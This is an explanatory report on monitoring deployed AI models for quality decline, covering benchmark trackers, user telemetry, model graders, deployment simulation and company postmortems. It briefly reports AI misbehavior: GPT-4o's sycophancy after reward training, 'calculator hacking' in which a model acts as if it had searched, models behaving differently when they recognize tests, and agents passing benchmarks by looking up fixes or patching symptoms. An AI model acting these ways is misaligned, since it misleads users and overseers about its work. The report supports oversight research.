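According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change has to reach 13.8 points to count as significant over one day (50 tasks), 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks). These thresholds may be too low, because the baseline also has error. If the baseline also comes from 1,400 independent runs, the four-week threshold rises to 3.7 points, though it rises less if the tasks are the same every day.

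In late January 2026 the tracker showed a significant fall, from a baseline of 58 percent to an average of 54 percent over the previous 30 days. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied to the alert on Hacker News that Anthropic had found a fault in the agent software. Anthropic had introduced the fault on January 26 and removed it on January 28.

The arithmetic does not support counting that as a success for the tracker. For a 30-day average to fall 4 points, the daily scores must fall by a total of 120 points. If the fault affected three daily runs, each would have had to drop 40 points, from 58 percent to 18. If it affected only two, each would have had to drop 60 points, which is impossible from a starting score of 58. One commenter described the actual decline as small and oscillating. A fault that lowered scores by 10 points a day for three days would have reduced the monthly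 average by one point.

So the confirmed fault can explain only part of the alert. The rest might be due to earlier faults, updates to Claude Code (which the tracker installs as they come out), or chance, since a 4-point fall is not far above the threshold. The monthly average also gave Anthropic little early warning, because engineers removed the fault at most three days after it appeared.

A co-author of SWE-bench, the older benchmark that SWE-Bench Pro is named after, suggested in the same discussion that MarginLab run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would produce as much data in one day as the tracker now collects in a month or two. At $2 to $3 a task, it would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. The co-author added that overloaded servers could account for some of the variation. Others objected that a tracker should detect worse answers caused by overload. A single daily run may miss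 them because it could always fall in a quiet hour.

### The spring of 2026

A fairer test came two months later, because Anthropic afterwards gave the dates of the decline. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning. This and two other changes led to weeks of complaints, and Anthropic had resolved all three by April 20.

On April 6, while users were arguing about a long analysis of the problem, StanAngeloff wrote in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that MarginLab's tracker "is reporting Nominal". The reduced setting had been in place for 33 days by then, so a 30-day average would have covered only days after the change. The tracker had therefore had time to detect a fall of about 4 points on its tasks, but it had not flagged the problem that users had noticed.

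This is a single reading that one user passed on, and "nominal" means only that no fall had crossed the threshold. The decline may have lowered scores on SWE-Bench Pro tasks by only a point or two, too little to distinguish from noise in the tracker's results. If MarginLab set the reasoning effort itself, the new default would not have affected its runs. One commenter suspected that the tracker was billed at API prices and so was unaffected by any cost-cutting aimed at subscribers, but its maker had already said that it ran on a subscription. Still, the result is disappointing, because the benchmark was built to detect this kind of decline in this product.

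*Mystery solved* repeats a claim by a group called BridgeMind that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, the model then behind Claude Code, fell from 83.3 to 68.3 percent on another benchmark. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks each run had and whether both runs used the same ones. If each run had 50 tasks and the two sets were different, any gap below about 17 points could plausibly be due to chance.

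Later data have not settled how well daily runs detect decline. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports daily results on SWE-Bench Pro up to about June 2026. Claude Code passed about 54 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.6 and about 65 percent with its successor, Opus 4.7. The 95 days probably include much of March and April, yet Brown mentions no dip in Opus 4.6's results. The benchmark easily detected the improvement in Opus 4.7, so it is less likely that the tasks were insensitive to all changes in model quality.

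Brown did find a decline at the end of the period, when Claude Code, after about a month near 65 percent, scored below its baseline for a week and ended at 52. Brown calls this significant and suggests a change in number precision, routing or load as possible causes. But the 52 percent is one day's result, and on 50 tasks a 13-point fall would not quite reach MarginLab's daily threshold. The full week below the baseline is better evidence, though checking an unchanged system on 95 days at the 5 percent level would produce about five false alarms on average. Brown also has a commercial interest in finding drift, since he sells access to many companies' models and advises readers to be ready to switch between them. Without a dated account from Anthropic, nobody outside the company can tell whether that week was a real decline or a false alarm.

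### What a pass rate leaves out

SWE-Bench Pro counts a task as solved when the program passes its tests, but maintainers of real projects require more. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, compares the two standards using SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same type. METR paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review code changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes included the original human solutions and ones written by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that passed the tests. Three projects are a small sample, though METR found that their tasks had typical pass rates for the benchmark.

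A model can therefore get worse in ways that matter to a maintainer and keep the same pass rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and that a maintainer would accept 40 of those 60 solutions. If the agent starts to patch symptoms instead of fixing their causes, the maintainer might accept only 25, while all 60 still pass. Programmers described similar behavior in April 2026, in the discussion that StanAngeloff started. They wrote that Claude kept choosing the "simplest fix", often a crude hack, and sometimes edited files before reading them. A decline of this kind could explain why the tracker stayed level. MarginLab could check by asking maintainers to compare solutions from February and March without telling them which month each came from.

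Stricter grading can lower scores so far that a decline is hard to detect. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark from June 2026 that gives credit only for code a maintainer would accept. On its hardest set, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 percent. A daily run of 50 such tasks would yield about seven passes, and a decline of a third would mean only two or three fewer. The same model scored 51.8 percent on the larger Extended set, which would leave far more room for a measurable drop.

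Very easy tasks also make decline hard to detect. A benchmark is saturated when a model passes nearly all of its tasks, and the model can then lose considerable skill before it starts to fail them. Hanks reports in *SWE-bench Pro* that scores on that benchmark's leaderboard have roughly tripled, partly for reasons unrelated to better models. It is now hard to tell how close the newest models are to saturating it. The standard public leaderboard had no entry for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, among others, when Morph checked it in September 2026. A tracker that moves to harder tasks as models improve has to collect a new baseline each time, and it can detect little until it has one.

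Some of the tasks are also faulty. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks and flagged more than a quarter of them, and according to Hanks it withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Such faults do more harm to a ranking of models than to a drift monitor. If a task's tests reject every correct solution, the model fails it every time, which wastes money but raises no false alarm. If a quarter of MarginLab's 50 tasks were like that, only about 37 would be useful. But MarginLab chose its own subset and may have avoided many of the faulty tasks.

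Faulty tests can mislead a monitor when passing them depends on a model's habits. Suppose a test requires a function name that the instructions never mention. A model that happens to use that name passes, but if an update leads it to use a different one, it fails even though its code works just as well. The formatting marks that models added around code in 2023 had the same effect.

The agent software also affects the score. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that OpenAI's models did better in the company's own Codex program than in a plain command-line set-up, by 4 percent for GPT-5.4 and up to 25 percent for GPT-5. It also warns that an agent with free use of the command line can look up the official fix in the project's history or on the internet unless someone prevents it. If an update to the agent's security settings blocked these lookups, the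 pass rate would fall even though the model could program as well as before.

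## Quality signals in live traffic

A provider can learn from far more than 50 tasks a day, because its logs record how people react to millions of answers. Some of those reactions depend on how good the answer was. For example, someone who gets code that doesn't run may resend the request, reword it, undo the edit or close the window.

### What people do after a bad answer

Each signal should move in a known direction when quality falls, but other things move it too.

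| Signal | When quality falls | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests | Rise | Dropped connections, or people who want a second version of a poem |
| Rephrased requests | Rise | Vague first requests, or wishes the user had not mentioned |
| Accepted code suggestions | Fall | The programmer's habits, the project, the version of the editor |
| Edits reverted or deleted | Rise | A change of plan, or stricter reviewing |
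| Abandoned sessions | Rise | The first answer was all the user needed |
| Conversation length | Rises, until people give up | Bigger projects |
| Return visits | Fall, often weeks later | Holidays, a cheaper rival, an employer that allows only one tool |

Users often rephrase a request for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected complaints, corrections and rephrasings from real conversations and asked a language model which would apply to anybody with the same question. The model classified only 48 percent that way. The rest depended on the person, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan.

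Code suggestions seem easier to interpret, because the editor records whether the programmer pressed tab to accept one. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) defines the accept rate as accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown, and cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between this rate and how productive programmers felt. It also defines a cancel rate, which counts only suggestions that the programmer dismissed by pressing escape, clicking or moving the cursor. This excludes suggestions that the programmer typed past and may not have read.

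The overall accept rate can also change when the usage mix changes. According to *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), accepted suggestions tend to come from developers and projects with a history of accepting them, and from older versions of the editor.

What users do with suggestions after accepting them might reveal more, but the results in *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) are discouraging. On average, participants accepted 18.4 suggestions, modified accepted suggestions 17.7 times and deleted them 0.6 times. If people already modify nearly everything they accept, the modification rate can't rise much when the model gets worse. The deletion rate could rise a lot, but deletions are so rare that a monitor would need a lot of data to detect a change.

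Abandoned sessions are the hardest signal to interpret. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) described withdrawing when a chatbot lost track of their goal, or writing the code themselves, instead of explaining what was wrong. But people also leave when they have what they need, and the log can look the same in both cases.

### How well the signals match people's judgement

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested whether the tone of a programmer's next message shows what the programmer thought of the last answer. They used nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers, containing about 36,000 messages, and had a language model rate the tone of every follow-up message. About 7 percent of all messages were negative and 1 percent positive. The developers clicked thumbs up or down on only 0.6 percent of the answers, so tone gave a signal about 13 times as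 often.

Two of the researchers then labeled a sample by hand. By then, the team had stopped the model from mistaking pasted error messages for anger. Its labels matched theirs in 75 percent of cases overall and 85 percent of negative cases. A program can therefore classify a programmer's mood fairly well, but a programmer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a wrong one. A developer's average tone in one four-week period was also only weakly correlated with whether they came back in the next. The correlation was 0.15, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation.

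A stricter check uses the user's own verdict. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which people had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Models had to identify the messages that followed those answers, which made up 17.8 percent of the total. They were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly, averaged over all thresholds. Guessing would score 17.8 percent, and the best model that saw only the user's message scored 33.1. The same model scored 32.0 when it saw only ChatGPT's answer, so seeing the user's reaction instead improved the score only slightly.

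Messages from one dialogue could end up in both the training and the test data, as months from one driver did in the LongROAD study. Saito and colleagues argue that this is harmless because each case uses at most two of the user's messages, but a trained model could still learn a person's style or topic. GPT-5.1, which had no training on these dialogues, scored 25.9 percent from the user's message and 20.3 percent from the answer, so the user's reaction helped, but the signal is weak.

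Programs can also miss feedback that a human reader would notice. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 conversations by hand and found feedback, mostly negative, in more than half of the later messages. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found 36 percent of it, and 61 percent of its flags were correct. Newer models probably do better, but even when praise is detected correctly, it can be a bad sign. In one of the study's two collections, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get round the model's safety rules, so an update that weakened those rules could make users sound happier.

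Most failures may draw no overt reaction from users. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. They found failures in 63 percent of the conversations. In 79 percent of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in another 9 percent the signs were mixed. The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves.

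These shares are rough, partly because most of the conversations contained only one user message and so couldn't show the user's reaction. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50 percent. Another reason is that the labels came from AI models. Opus and GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) when both worked from the same summary of each conversation, but 0.62 when each read the conversation itself.

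A monitor can still detect decline when many users don't react visibly to failures, but it takes longer. Suppose failures rise from 10 to 12 percent of conversations and users react visibly to 21 percent of them. Visible failures then rise from 2.1 to about 2.5 percent of conversations. By the sample-size formula, a provider needs about 20,000 conversations in each period to detect this change, compared with 3,800 if it could see every failure, but a large service handles 20,000 within minutes.

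The main risk is that the share of failures users react to changes along with the failure rate. If the new model's mistakes are more convincing and users react to only 17 percent of them, visible failures fall slightly, to 2.04 percent, even though actual failures have risen by a fifth.

### The Bing fault that raised revenue

A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing once gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Bing's executives tracked the company's share of all searches and its revenue per search as long-term goals, so the bug looked like a large improvement by those measures.

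People who did not find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more advertisements, because the ordinary results were so bad that the advertisements beside them became relatively more useful. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until customers go elsewhere.

They recommend splitting the number of queries into its parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

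Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month, with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A fault then drives some people away, so sessions drop to 9.5 per user, but the remaining sessions take 2.4 queries each. Total queries rise to 22,800, and the drop in return visits is visible only if sessions per user are tracked separately.

Kohavi and colleagues treat sessions per user as the key measure because satisfied people return. A fall in queries per session is good only if people complete their task, since it can also mean that they gave up. But sessions per user gives a late warning, as the search experiment by Song and colleagues showed.

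An AI company could misread its own figures in the same way. If a coding agent needs three attempts at a job that used to take one, users send more messages, spend more time in the app and buy more tokens. A monitor that treated these increases as good signs would report an improvement, at least until customers began to leave.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. It also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update changed the model's tendencies more than its skill, but it passed through the same review that would have to catch a loss of skill.

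OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. The follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was published on May 2 and describes the training and review in detail.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor answers that agree with them. The update also included other changes, such as fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

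| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, such as mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behavior was slightly off, mostly in tone and style |
| A test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI relied on good numbers despite a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

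The A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The ratings are user reports, and the patterns of use are passive telemetry. The ratings were not an independent measure of quality, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. Such a model will tend to get more thumbs-ups whether or not its answers have improved. Patterns of use may have had a similar weakness, since people who enjoy flattery have no reason to stop using the model in the first few days.

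The offline evaluations missed the problem for a different reason. None of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related matters such as emotional reliance. Running a coding benchmark more often will not reveal that a model has started to praise bad business plans.

OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Information from live use therefore revealed the problem about three days after the release began. OpenAI does not say which information came from telemetry and which from user reports, though it thanked "everyone who's spoken up", so the episode is poor evidence that passive data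 alone would have been enough.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it said it would announce even small updates in future.

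### Models that grade real conversations

Behavior in the logs is easy to count but hard to interpret. A provider can instead have a language model read a sample of real conversations and judge how well they went. Users may not want anyone to read what they wrote, so this method needs a privacy filter.

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, is an early example of such a filter. A language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out personal details, software groups similar summaries together, and a model gives each group a title. Analysts see the groups instead of the conversations, and Clio hides small groups because they might identify someone.

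Clio mainly shows what people use Claude for. To monitor quality, the model would also have to grade each conversation, such as by recording whether the user got what they asked for. Analysts could then compare this week's grades for database questions with last week's, which would remove some of the effect of a changing usage mix. Rao and colleagues cite two limits that Clio's makers acknowledge. Its findings may not carry over to other AI systems, and more privacy means less detail. The loss of detail could matter a lot for monitoring quality, because a rule that hides small groups can also hide a fault that affects few people.

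OpenAI has used graders to look for misbehavior. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which reasoning models search old ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT caused it. The models search only conversations from people whose settings allow it, and they sort what they find into themes.

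OpenAI's models were about twice as likely to break the company's published rules in conversations where the mood worsened. Sheahan does not give the underlying rates or explain who decided that a rule had been broken. If the same models judged both mood and rule-breaking, their biases could explain part of the link. The method also recovered known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from conversation text alone, which is more encouraging for detecting version changes. However, those differences were large and widely discussed, and a small decline would be harder to detect.

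A user's reaction can reveal mistakes that are hard to see in the response alone. In one of the examples, someone asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and it wrote one that removed entire rows. The code might have passed as a fair reading of an ambiguous request. The mistake became obvious only when the user replied, annoyed, that all the data had gone.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how often a grader misses errors of this kind. They planted an error in a good answer, for example by cutting the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then tried to repair the answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment and once without, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged which result was better. When only the attempt with the comment had fixed the error, the judge preferred the fixed answer 81 percent of the time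 if a small model had made the repairs, but only 55 percent if a strong model had. The errors that the strong model failed to fix without the comment were presumably subtler, and so harder for the judge to notice too.

With complaints from real conversations, the figures were 54 and 34 percent. These figures are less reliable because another model labeled which answers were fixed, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human check on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors). The judge could also return a tie, so it did not necessarily choose the worse answer in the other 66 percent of cases.

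A grader that makes mistakes can still detect a decline if it makes the same mistakes every week. But if a model gets worse only at work the grader cannot judge, the model's scores stay level. This risk is especially high when a provider uses the deployed model to grade itself.

### Old conversations, new model

The other method between telemetry and tests keeps the requests fixed and changes the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next answer. Graders look for new kinds of misbehavior and count the known kinds to forecast how common each will be. After the release, the same graders count them in live traffic to check the forecast.

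The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared a simulation with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulated conversations also looked real, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. A detector classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of live traffic and at least 98.9 percent of ordinary evaluations.

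The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, which is that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the true rate in 11 of 20 categories, but on average it was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes but only 3 of the 9 with small ones, so a team looking for slow drift would get little from it in its current form.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation used the right weights, but Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated service and the deployed one, and much less to changes in what people asked.

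They also found that a typical misbehavior rate varied more within one model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt and in users' requests may both have contributed. Running the same stored conversations through the live service every week could help separate the two, because the requests would not change. This would in effect be a scheduled evaluation with realistic tasks, although they would slowly go out of date.

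To measure capability, the graders would have to recognize wrong answers, which is harder than spotting forbidden ones. The main study also left out business customers, the API, the Codex coding agent and conversations with attached files, where much of the demanding work takes place. Agents are difficult to simulate because their tools act on files and websites that have since changed. In a separate test on OpenAI employees' Codex sessions, a language model simulated the tools. It had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time and records of past tool calls, among other aids, and a detector could not distinguish the resulting sessions from real ones.

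Outsiders can use WildChat in place of private logs. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64 percent of the time.

### What practitioners say is missing

Rao and colleagues gathered the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies at workshops in 2025, and reviewed 87 papers. They found no trusted standards for monitoring a deployed system. Participants were unsure what to measure or what to do when a measurement changed. One asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, and another complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results.

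A developer also often does not know how people use its model inside another firm's product, and contracts or privacy law may prevent that firm from sharing its logs. The publication lists drift detection among the unsolved problems and leaves open how often to monitor and how much of the work people should check by hand. How people interact with these systems came up more among workshop participants than in the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a hint that researchers have neglected the subject.

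## What companies found when users reported a decline

Companies sometimes investigate complaints about their models and publish the results. Outsiders then learn details they could rarely discover themselves, such as when a fault began and what the company's monitoring showed at the time. Three published investigations, two by Anthropic and one by OpenAI, give enough detail to compare user reports with usage data and tests.

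### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, staff could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. They opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults that overlapped in time.

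One cause was a routing error. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Starting on August 5, 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, the rule that spreads requests over servers, that sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. Complaints also jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with such an ordinary change.

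The fault affected some users much more than others, because once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too. Two people who disagreed online about whether Claude had got worse could therefore both have been right about their own experience. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which also offers Claude, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18 percent.

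On August 25, Anthropic introduced a different fault, a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The model occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so a reply in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program an obvious syntax error. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice in which Anthropic said it had rolled back the software for Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours. The dates match this fault, but Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output for five more days, until September 2. Anthropic had apparently not yet understood the extent of the problem.

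The last fault was in how the software picks each token. It normally keeps the most likely candidates and draws one at random. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that the most likely token sometimes dropped out, and had added a workaround. This happened because the model computed probabilities in 16 bits, while the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. The token with the highest probability could then differ from one step to another.

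On August 26, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that dealt with the precision problem, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. After the words "The capital of France is", for instance, the software might drop "Paris" and select from the remaining tokens. Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4, and for Opus 3 on September 12 after noticing user reports consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there as well.

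### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally checks its service with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and tries changes on a small group of servers or users before a full release. The evaluations did not show the decline users reported. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a stray token breaks a line of code, the model may repair the line after getting an error message and then pass the test. A benchmark that checks only the final result records a success, even though a user would have seen the mistake and waited for the repair.

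In a hypothetical example, a fault causes an error in 10 percent of an agent's tasks, and the agent repairs nine out of ten of these errors. A pass rate of 80 percent would then fall to 79.2 percent. By the sample-size formula, a team would need about 40,000 tasks from before the fault and another 40,000 from after it to detect this drop reliably. If the team also counted tasks with any error, including repaired ones, and that share rose from 5 to 15 percent, it would need only about 140 tasks from each period.

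The evaluations were also unlikely to trigger some of the faults. A test sent to a correctly configured server cannot reveal that the public service is sending requests to the wrong one. The compiler fault depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and has promised more sensitive ones that run continuously on its production systems.

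Anthropic's account also mentions no measure of everyday use that gave a warning. At the hypothetical complaint rates used earlier, detecting a fault in the overall rate takes about 24 million requests on each side of the comparison if the fault affects 0.8 percent of traffic, but only about 65,000 if it affects 16 percent. The jump in complaints on August 29 fits this arithmetic. By then the signal was strong, but Anthropic lacked a way to connect it to a particular change. A chart of complaints for each group of servers, with the date of every change marked, might have provided one.

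### What engineers were allowed to read

Privacy rules slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can see users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore could not freely examine the failures they needed to reproduce a fault. When a frustrated user left without clicking thumbs-down, they usually had no case to study.

One advantage of user reports, unrelated to how well users judge quality, is that they give engineers permission to read the conversation. But engineers then study the failures people choose to send in, which may differ from the rest. For example, a fault in medical or legal conversations could stay hidden longer because people hesitate to share them.

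Some passive measures don't require anyone to read the data. Software could count the replies to English prompts that contain Thai characters and compare the counts between groups of servers, without revealing anything about any user. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. But such a count detects only symptoms that someone has thought to look for, and before August few people would have thought to look for Thai. Anthropic has also promised tools for investigating users' feedback without weakening their privacy.

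*Model output quality* (2025), the log on Anthropic's public status page, shows how long the company took to understand the problem. Anthropic opened an incident there in the first week of September, about four weeks after the routing error began. On September 9 it described two faults it had fixed and said it was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. It added Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12 and published the full account on September 17. It thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults.

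### Codex in October 2025

OpenAI released gpt-5-codex, a model for its programming agent Codex, on September 15, 2025. Complaints that Codex was getting worse increased over the following weeks. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) says that neither the team's own use nor its "top-line product metrics" gave immediate evidence of a problem, but the team investigated anyway.

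OpenAI began by improving the command that Codex users type to send feedback. Engineers could then trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the set-up that customers had. Before that, employees who saw nothing wrong may have been using a different product.

The team then looked for causes in the usage data. It trained models to predict hourly user retention from details of each request, including the program version, operating system, time of day, subscription type and hardware. Hourly retention presumably means whether someone using Codex in one hour came back in a later one. Separately, the team ran evaluations on each type of machine and found slightly worse performance on some older hardware. The retention data gave this finding "some support", and OpenAI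 removed those machines.

Of the three investigations, this is the clearest case of passive telemetry contributing to a repair. The top-line figures could look normal because slightly lower retention on a small group of machines would hardly move the overall average. Tibo does not publish the size of the effect. A model with many facts to choose from can find a link by chance, so the evaluations were needed to make the retention result believable.

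Another fault was in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required format. The fault led the model to produce sequences of tokens unlike those it had learned from, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. In one example, an English explanation of some code ended in Korean. OpenAI estimated that this affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions. A coding benchmark might well have missed it, since a program can pass its tests whatever language the explanation is in.

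Part of the apparent decline came from how people were using Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues from there, a step called compaction. A growing share of sessions used compaction, and evaluations confirmed that results got worse each time it happened. People were also connecting more outside tools. An unchanged Codex would therefore have seemed worse to someone whose projects were growing, although OpenAI was able to improve how compaction worked.

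OpenAI ruled out most of the other possible causes. Prompt changes from the previous two months had not lowered performance, and neither had web search. Engineers reviewed more than 100 code changes to the API that Codex relies on and found two extra line breaks in the model's input, which did not affect its work. OpenAI concluded that the complaints stemmed from a combination of smaller faults and changes in behavior over time, rather than a single large fault. It set up a permanent team to monitor Codex's performance in real use.

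### A Codex fault that the investigation missed

At least one more fault was in the product while OpenAI was investigating. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, describes a security measure that shipped on October 1, 2025. Before Codex started, the measure deleted the settings that tell programs where to find certain shared libraries. A program that Codex then ran might fail to find the fast mathematics library on the user's computer and use a slow one without warning. In johnzfitch's test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. Work that should have run on a graphics chip could be 100 to 300 times slower.

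johnzfitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty version came out. The account comes from the person who takes credit for the discovery, but its central claim is well supported. It quotes OpenAI's release notes, which thank johnzfitch for the investigation, and it links to the code changes. Nothing in it establishes how many people the fault affected.

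The fault can explain at most some of the complaints about Codex, because the complaints began before October 1 and the fault slowed only the programs that Codex ran, on computers with particular set-ups. It may account for some of the October complaints. Users told OpenAI that tasks were taking much longer than they expected. The team found that its own response times had improved but that the model sometimes retried a task with a longer time limit. A program slowed by a missing library could produce that pattern, though nobody has shown that it did.

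OpenAI had evaluated every version of the program from 0.40 to the newest, including 0.43, where the fault first shipped, and found equal performance across a number of evaluations. The fault depended on where a computer kept its libraries, and OpenAI's test computers presumably did not keep theirs in the places that caused trouble.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and again could not at first distinguish them from normal variation. It initially could not reproduce the problems through its evaluations or its employees' use. Anthropic eventually traced them to three changes, none of which altered the models.

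On March 4, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. A message in the product explained the change, and most users kept the new default. Before the release, Anthropic's tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks, which the company judged a good trade. Many users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7. It learned from the complaints, rather than from its test scores, how much the loss mattered to people.

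On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make old conversations quicker to resume. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting all but the latest piece at every turn for the rest of the session. For example, if Claude had left a slow function alone because another program relied on its timing, then after a long break Claude could still see the function but not the reason for leaving it, and might speed it up. Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

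The bug got through code reviews by people and by AI, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An ordinary benchmark would probably have missed it too, because a benchmark runs its tasks without hour-long breaks. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug hard to reproduce, and one suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on April 10. When Anthropic later had models review the faulty code changes together with the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

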